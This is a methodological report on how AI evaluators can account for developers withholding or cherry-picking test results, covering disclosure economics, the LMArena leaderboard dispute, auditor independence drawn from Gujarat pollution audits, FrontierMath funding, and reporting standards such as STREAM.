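*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as it likes, but it can't lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples". If the box held seven, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude it holds exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) similarly finds that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds about a product to be unfavourable.

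Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better by revealing theirs. Once those students do, the rest average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals theirs too. This continues until only students at the very bottom have no reason to reveal their grades.

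By this reasoning, outsiders should assume the worst about the business agents. But the argument requires several conditions, any of which can fail: outsiders know that the results exist and can check them, publishing has no downside for the developer, and readers draw the right conclusion from the developer's silence.

### When the developer may have no results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not harm their business. One answer is that a manager may have nothing to publish and no way to prove it. Similarly, a developer with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test.

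Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and p is the chance that the developer has no test result. A developer that has a result publishes it only if it is better than what outsiders would assume from silence. Call that cut-off T. Silent developers then come in two kinds:

- those with no result, who make up a share p of all developers and have an average quality of 0.5;
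- those with a result below T, who make up a share (1 − p) × T and have an average quality of T ÷ 2.

Outsiders' estimate for a silent developer is the average over both kinds, and at the cut-off it equals T:

T = [p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × T × T ÷ 2] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × T]

This rearranges to (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the solution is

T = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If the developer has a 50% chance of having a result, it hides any result below T = 0.414. If the chance is 90%, T falls to 0.24, so a developer that outsiders expect to have results can hide only the worst ones.

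For the invented assistant, suppose the evaluator starts out thinking that the business agents' error rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and that internal use has the same 2% rate as the tested part. If the developer says nothing about the agents, the model gives these estimates:

| Chance that the developer has results | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result | Expected error rate for the agents | Overall error rate |
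|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 68% | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| 100% | All | 20.0% | 5.6% |

The buyer in the earlier example would accept an overall rate of up to 5%. The estimate exceeds that limit only if the chance that the developer has results is above about 97%. In the request log, the developer confirmed that it had results for the agents, which makes its silence about those results much more informative. It gave no such confirmation for internal use, so its silence there is less informative.

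The 20% is the top of the range the evaluator assumed, so these figures illustrate how far silence can shift an estimate and shouldn't be reported as measurements. They also assume that publishing has no downside for the developer. Smith's lecture covers models in which it does, because the information would help competitors or costs money to verify. If publishing the agent results hurt the developer as much as appearing to have an error rate two percentage points higher, the developer would hide any rate above 16%, and outsiders should expect 18% from a silent developer rather than 20%.

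As with the request for an empty account, the evaluator can test this explanation by asking for something easier to disclose, such as a single error rate with no customer details.

Smith also notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they hide it. A developer that expects more evaluations has a similar reason to be frank.

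Readers often think too well of a party that withholds information. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants had private information that they could reveal to others. These participants tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on readers to notice an omission. If the developer has tested the business agents and declined to share the results, the evaluator should say so next to the headline error rate.

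### The best of many results

A developer can also mislead by publishing a genuine result without mentioning the others. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score. Each score is the true value plus some luck, so the best score comes from the luckiest version.

If luck follows a bell curve, a single score has about a 7% chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. With ten scores, the chance that at least one is that lucky is about 50%. On average, the best score is too high by the following amounts:

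| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Suppose ten versions of the invented assistant all have a true API error rate of 4.5%, and the developer runs 400 tasks on each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is about one percentage point, so the lowest of the ten will typically be about 3%. The developer could publish that figure with a correct count of errors and tasks, and nobody could find a mistake in it.

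The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new tasks. Its luck in the first round doesn't carry over, so if all the versions are equally good, its second result will average 4.5%. If they differ in quality, the chosen one may be better than the rest, and the second test will show roughly how much better.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection concerns LMArena, the leaderboard where Meta's tuned version of Llama 4 scored so well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of the site's comparisons, or "battles". The data covered 243 models from 42 developers and other providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

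"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena under false names and didn't have to publish the scores. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. It found none from academic labs.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to LMArena without disclosing that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The team also simulated testing more variants, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points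 from 20 variants in another.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received less than 30% combined. Companies that ran their own models saw every question sent to those models, but others often had to rely on public data or request a 20% share.

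Those questions are useful for training because many recur. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with no LMArena data, it beat a Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from LMArena questions. With 70% of the mixture from LMArena, it won 49.9%. The improvement didn't carry over to a general knowledge test, where its score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

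Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active, so its score won't reflect any later increase in the questions it is good at.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. LMArena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and let any company submit as many variants as its system could handle. By its count, it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI.

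LMArena also said that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrank towards zero as new users voted. It objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. It also said the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise.

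LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical copies would gain about 16 points. A gain of 100 would require real differences between the variants, and finding the best one is a legitimate reason to test them.

But its answer about noise doesn't address the problem. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies so that any gap between their scores would be noise. A company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise, and on this leaderboard 17 points made a difference of four places.

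Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its researchers began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than larger rivals' models. LMArena, now called Arena, depends on developers to supply models and, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by selling evaluations to customers that include AI labs.

### What has changed since

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 introduced a "provisional" label for a model's score if more than 10 variants had been in private testing at once. The label stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models publicly and, from July, to share all the votes behind the leaderboard.

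By April 2026, the "preliminary" label no longer depended on the number of variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the label applies to the score of any model tested anonymously before release until the model collects enough new votes, but it doesn't say how many are enough. If a model appears on Arena before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena says it can't stop testing a public model once testing has begun, and it will publish the score. It now promises to release only "a fraction" of its data.

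These changes correct for luck fairly well, because new votes work like a second test of the chosen version, but they don't show readers how much selection took place. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results in private, and only the released version gets a public score. The policy doesn't commit Arena to publishing the number of variants or the scores of the rejected ones. New votes also can't correct for the advantage a company gains by using private tests to learn what Arena's voters like, since the new voters probably like the same things.

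Arena publishes changes to its rankings in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in the entry, but readers can at least see that earlier votes no longer count.

### When a selected sample tells you more

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a sample the developer has picked can be at least as good evidence as a random one, if the reader knows how the selection worked.

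Suppose a developer publishes the best of ten scores for equally good versions and says that it did so. The reader can subtract the expected 1.54 standard deviations of luck. The corrected score is more precise than a single random score because the best of ten is nearly always lucky by a similar amount. Its luck has a standard deviation of only 0.59, compared with 1 for a random score, so the corrected score is about as precise as the average of three random scores, though less precise than all ten together.

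Whether selection helps an informed reader depends on how luck is distributed. Di Tillio and colleagues found that it helps when luck follows a bell curve. In a 2017 draft, they found that it can hurt when extreme values are common enough. The best score is then often a fluke, and the reader can't tell how much to subtract for luck. AI tests can produce such flukes if one version happens to find a loophole in the scoring.

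A reader who doesn't know how many versions the developer tried is mostly guessing at the correction. The correction is zero for one version and two standard deviations for 27, so the uncertainty is larger than the noise in a single score.

The developer's choice of which cases to show works in a similar way. University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* analyzes whether an examiner should set questions at random or let the candidate choose from a larger batch. If a candidate picks her best three topics out of 20 and does badly on them, the examiner can infer that she would probably do no better on the other 17.

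Suppose the developer of the invented assistant has 20 business customers and shows the evaluator the logs of the three with the lowest error rates: 4%, 5% and 6%. Each of the other 17 must have an error rate of at least 6%. The evaluator couldn't conclude that if the same three rates came from customers chosen at random. The evaluator does have to trust that the developer picked the three lowest, but it can test this by asking for the logs of a fourth customer, chosen by lottery. A rate below 6% would prove that the developer hadn't.

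### Register tests and count every run

An evaluator can learn more from these results by asking the developer to register each test before anyone knows the outcome. The entry should name the version, the tasks, the number of variants and runs, the scoring rule, the main result and a date for reporting it. If the date passes with no result, outsiders can ask whether the developer abandoned the test or ran it without reporting the result. If the plan is secret, the developer can leave a copy with the evaluator or publish a cryptographic hash of it, so that any later change can be detected.

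A developer could defeat the register by running tests privately first and registering only those it expects its system to pass. An evaluator needs access to the company's computing logs to look for unregistered runs; test accounts aren't enough. A developer could also register hundreds of tests and draw attention to the ones with good results, so each entry needs a main result chosen in advance.

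The final report should state how many runs the developer started, finished, discarded and published, and why it discarded any. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test privately at once, perhaps to three. Having every score is best, but if the developer will reveal only how many there were, the evaluator can still roughly correct the best score for that number or insist on a second test.

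The same accounting should cover participants. If companies can withdraw from a study without public notice, as METR allowed in its study of four AI companies, readers can't tell whether the results cover every company that took part or only those that stayed.

### Let the evaluator choose

The evaluator can ask the developer for a list of all its internal tests, without results, and choose for itself which ones to see in full. The choice should be partly random. Suppose the list has 40 tests and four of them went badly. If the developer picks ten to show, they may include none of the four, whereas an evaluator who draws ten at random has a 70% chance of getting at least one.

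The developer can still leave a test that went badly off the list. The evaluator can check for omissions by comparing the list with the register, or by asking staff in interviews which tests they worked on.

### Ask what a bad result would have looked like

Before giving a favourable result much weight, the evaluator should ask what the developer would have shown if the system had done badly. Suppose unsafe business agents pass any one test 30% of the time and safe ones 80%. If the developer registers a single test and the agents pass it, the odds that they are unsafe fall by a factor of about 2.7 (80% ÷ 30%).

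Suppose the developer runs ten independent tests and shows only one that the agents passed. Unsafe agents would have a 97% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and safe agents would almost always pass at least one. The evaluator would very likely see a pass whether or not the agents were safe, so seeing one barely changes the odds that they are.

The best time to ask the developer what it will share is before the tests begin, when nobody has a result to defend. The evaluator of the invented assistant could ask, "If the agents fail more than 12% of their tasks, what will you give us?" and record the answer in the request log. A developer that has promised the full results will find it awkward to call them "still preliminary" later.

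## Protect the evaluator's judgment from the developer's influence

A developer can influence what an evaluator concludes as well as what it sees, usually without asking for anything. An evaluator that needs the developer's money or access next year knows which findings would put that money or access at risk. Most evaluations also involve dozens of small decisions that an honest person could make either way.

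### How findings soften without an instruction

Suppose the evaluator of the invented assistant marks the 400 API answers and makes eight mistakes. It flags four harmless answers as serious errors and misses four real ones. The mistakes cancel out, so its total of 18 errors, or 4.5%, is correct. The developer asks it to recheck those 18. The evaluator removes the four wrong flags and reports 14 errors, or 3.5%. Each correction was right, but the new figure is too low because nobody rechecked the 382 answers that passed, which include the four missed errors.

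Any evaluator could make this mistake, but one that depends on the developer is more likely to. Developers complain about harsh marks but seldom about lenient ones, and evaluators consider complaints more carefully when they need the developer's goodwill. To avoid the problem, a second person can mark all 400 answers without seeing the first marks or knowing which answers the developer disputed.

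Findings can also soften without any evaluator changing its mind, because some evaluators are stricter than others. If a developer keeps inviting back the ones whose reports it considered reasonable, the evaluators who know its systems best will tend to be the lenient ones, even if they all report what they believe.

Evaluators can depend on a developer because they have regular contracts with that company alone, own shares in it or hope to work there (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Shares are a particular problem because many skilled assessors come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time. Koivula and Tlaie compare the risk of such dependence to the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

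### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how much auditors' dependence on the companies they audit matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The formal safeguards were strong: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Yet plants and auditors said in interviews that a report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

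Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
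2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

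Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with an independent measurement. Across all pollutants, the approximate results were:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that backchecks found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
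| Difference, which measures false reporting | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist, about a third of passing readings were false under the old rules and about one in twelve under the new ones.

Readings of airborne particles show how the auditors had misreported. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The backchecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A reading just under the limit was probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a very low one.

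In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when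 it was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests the new pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised when it started. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Even with better auditors, the evidence had gaps. Around three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that these included some especially dirty plants under the old rules.

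### What carries over to AI

Backchecks are the easiest part to copy, because a second organisation could re-mark a random fifth of an evaluator's transcripts without access to the model. In the example of the API answers, it would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of seeing at least one of the four missed errors. The evaluator wouldn't know in advance which answers the second organisation would check.

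Repeating the tests themselves would be harder. The developer would have to keep the same version running and give another team access. If the second team got a different score, it might be because that team was better at elicitation. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared the results with a legal limit. AI evaluators rarely have such a clear standard, so it is also hard to base their pay on accuracy, except for routine marking.

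A flat fee, agreed in advance and high enough to pay for the planned tests, would work for AI too. Random assignment is less promising. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so an auditor that lost one client could find another. AI has only a few leading developers and few organisations able to test their most advanced models. An evaluator that falls out with one developer could lose much of its work, and choosing randomly between two or three evaluators would leave most of that dependence in place.

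Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to a client for more than a year when they need time to learn about it. That would suit embedded evaluators, who have to learn a company's systems before they can find problems in them. The researchers also think reputation may encourage honesty more strongly when there are only a few auditors, but recent US experience makes them doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator.

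Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants studied. AI developers, by contrast, can still turn most evaluators away. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. A developer may change little in response to an accurate report if nobody has the power to act on it.

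### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund similar to Gujarat's central pool. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society.

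Assessors would have to meet standards for experience and security and move on from a company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference. The proposal calls for sanctions against companies that retaliate. These matter because a company that can't withhold payment could still punish assessors by making their work difficult.

The proposal would cut the direct link between a favourable report and the next payment, but evaluators' independence would also depend on details outside the funding formula. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the founding members and supply the first money. Unless companies had committed to pay for several years, or a law required them to pay, they could threaten to leave. They would also still control access to their models, so they could refuse to admit an assessor the fund had paid. Members would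 therefore need to agree to admit any assessor the fund chooses, except for stated reasons such as a security risk.

Donations can also free evaluators from depending on the developer's money, though an evaluator with one large donor may hesitate to disappoint that donor. Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropy has helped keep evaluators going but is too small and unpredictable to support the whole field.

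### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying for them.

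Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. A company may have good reasons to commission a hard test, and needs the questions to run it. But readers judging the benchmark in November didn't know that one of the companies it would rank had paid for it, and outsiders couldn't verify a verbal promise.

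Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. A model that did much worse on those than on the rest might have learned the other answers in training. With 50 problems and a true score near 25%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the check could detect widespread memorisation but would probably miss a small advantage.

An evaluator should refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funder. It should publish the funder's name, what the money paid for and what the funder could see, and give contributors the same information before they start work. Disclosure lets readers and contributors take the funder's influence into account in time to act on it, though it doesn't remove that influence.

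### AEF-1 and the September letter

An evaluator that is alone in insisting on such terms may lose the work to a less demanding rival, much as Gujarat's plants could shop around for cheap and lenient auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a common standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. If enough evaluators adopt it, a developer that wants a credible evaluation will find it harder to get one on terms weaker than the standard's.

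AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, names AEF-1 as an example of the terms that companies should adopt and links to early uses by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit if companies accepted its demands. It sets out five conditions for embedded evaluations:

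| Condition | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on their findings. |
| Several evaluators | Companies admit organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff. |
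| Transparency | Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and speak promptly to the company's board. Companies can redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit. |
| No retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering findings. |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can talk to relevant staff one to one. |

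The first condition forbids payments that depend on the findings, but not other payments from developers. A flat fee could still influence an evaluator that hopes the developer will hire it again. The demand for continued funding addresses this problem better than the first condition does, although the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money.

The letter also leaves developers free to choose their evaluators. Admitting several evaluators would help, since one might report what another left out. But if a developer picked all of them for their mild reports, their agreement would be weak evidence. In Gujarat, plants under the new rules could not choose or dismiss their auditors.

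The demand for private conversations with staff goes well beyond the terms of OpenAI's first pilots. Employees must also feel safe having these conversations, and a dispute at OpenAI that autumn gave some employees reason to be careful.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's own inquiry. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had investigated and confirmed violations of its policies (*OpenAI parts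 ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

The three gave their side in a joint letter and in separate posts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to the news site The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor a new model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't done so.

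Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals "pretextual". According to the joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

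OpenAI rejected this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and described them as a response to a breach of trust. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including keeping its commitment to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

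Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, perhaps partly because they are personnel matters, and the only evidence of what managers told the researchers is the researchers' own accounts. OpenAI's statement to NPR suggests that contact with an outside group was at least part of its complaint. On the other hand, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

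The dismissals could affect later evaluations even if they were justified. The three researchers said current employees had become afraid to speak up. An employee who doesn't know which conversations are allowed may say as little as possible, and the evaluator may take that silence to mean there is nothing to report.

An evaluator can ask the developer to tell staff in writing what they may discuss and with whom, and who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The agreement should say that answering questions within those limits won't count against an employee. The evaluator should also record when the developer removes or replaces a contact during the work, and any requests that stall as a result.

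### Criticism of the evaluators' own outlook

Other critics worry about the evaluators' own beliefs. Curi reports that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, have faced criticism for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies.

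Personal connections between evaluators and AI companies are easy to find. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR told Curi that it takes no money from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to test their models.

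That is a reasonable defence against the charge of financial dependence, and it explains why the ties are hard to avoid, but it doesn't address the worry about outlook. A financially independent evaluator can still expect to find danger, which may lead it to read an ambiguous result as a warning sign. Dependence on a developer biases an evaluator the other way, but nobody can assume the two biases cancel out. A group worried mainly about losing control of AI may also test thoroughly for sabotage but never check whether the assistant gives bad financial advice.

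Evaluators from outside these groups would have other conflicts of interest. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. A competitor wouldn't need the developer's goodwill, but it would gain from a bad report and might learn trade secrets while writing one. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and they may hope for more business from the companies they assess.

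The letter's proposal to use several evaluators with different viewpoints is more practical, provided they work on the same evidence. For the invented assistant, the evaluators could include one team that expects the business agents to be dangerous and another that expects them to be safe. The teams could agree on what counts as a serious error, mark the same transcripts separately and publish every case on which they disagree.

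## Report an incomplete evaluation

Most people who rely on an evaluation will read only its summary, and many will see only a single number quoted by someone else. For the invented assistant, that number could easily be the 2% error rate, and those readers won't see a note in an appendix about the untested business agents.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three questions for readers: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim? When part of the system went untested, readers can't answer the last question unless the report tells them:

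- the claim, written as a target quantity;
- the version, settings and safeguards tested, and whether customers get the same ones;
- the coverage, what it is a share of, and who supplied the figures;
- the access and time the developer granted, and what it refused;
- who chose the tests and the parts to be tested, and whether they had already seen results;
- how many runs produced no result, and how the evaluator counted them;
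- what kind of information the developer redacted, and whether any conclusion depends on it;
- the conclusion that each gap prevents.

The last item saves readers from working out the consequences themselves. They may mistake "Business agents were not tested" for a detail, but they are much less likely to overlook "Nobody outside the company knows how often the business agents make serious errors, so this report gives no error rate for the assistant as a whole."

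### What existing guidance requires

The most detailed guidance is for developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for model reports (also called system cards), in which developers publish their safety tests. The first version covers sets of test questions about chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues think others could easily extend it to areas such as cybersecurity. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can meet all of them if it gives readers enough detail to see that the test was badly designed.

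Several of the criteria cover gaps in testing or reporting. A developer that ran only some of a test's questions has to explain how it chose them. If it tested an earlier version of the model, it has to estimate how much the released version's abilities differ. It may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

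STREAM also asks what evidence would have changed the report's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. If more than about 7.1% of the invented assistant's chat and API tasks had ended in serious errors, its overall rate would have exceeded the buyer's 5% limit even if the business agents had made none (0.7 × 7.1% ≈ 5%). But no result could have shown that the assistant was within the limit, because even with no errors in chat and the API, the overall rate could have been as high as 30%. The evaluator could have worked this out before running any tests.

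Developers' reports have tended to leave this out. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 16 criteria out of 23, at least one report met it in full or in part. No report met the other seven, which included saying what evidence would have overturned the conclusions. All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. They also helped write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

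Their examples show how much an omission can matter. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later used a harder format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but few readers would have guessed that a harder one might reveal an improvement.

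*What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the minimum that outside evaluators should disclose. It is guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance also lists information to withhold from the public, such as working methods for breaking safeguards and questions that developers could use for training. An evaluator that withholds questions should still describe how it made and checked them. The guidance suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer.

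The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated tests and does not address how to interpret results. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have excluded. They should also record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. If a model's output describes the situation as a test, they should report that alongside the score.

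| What a reader needs | STREAM | ISED | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability and threat in question, and which scores would settle the matter | Purpose and intended context of use | A precise definition of what the test measures |
| Version | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | Version and settings | Version, provider, settings and safeguards |
| Coverage | Number of questions, and how the developer chose them | Where the results may not apply | What the evaluator excluded |
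| Access and time | Time to consider results before release; nothing on refusals | Nothing on refusals | Nothing on refusals |
| Who chose the tests | The developer's part in creating the test | Reasons for the method; conflicts of interest | Reasons for choosing each test |
| Missing results | Number of runs, and how far refusals by the model affected the test | No specific rule | Full logs, which the evaluator keeps |
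| Redactions | An independent body's statement about withheld details | What the evaluator should withhold; nothing on developers' redactions | Nothing |
| Conclusion each gap prevents | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | General limits on interpretation | Outside its scope |

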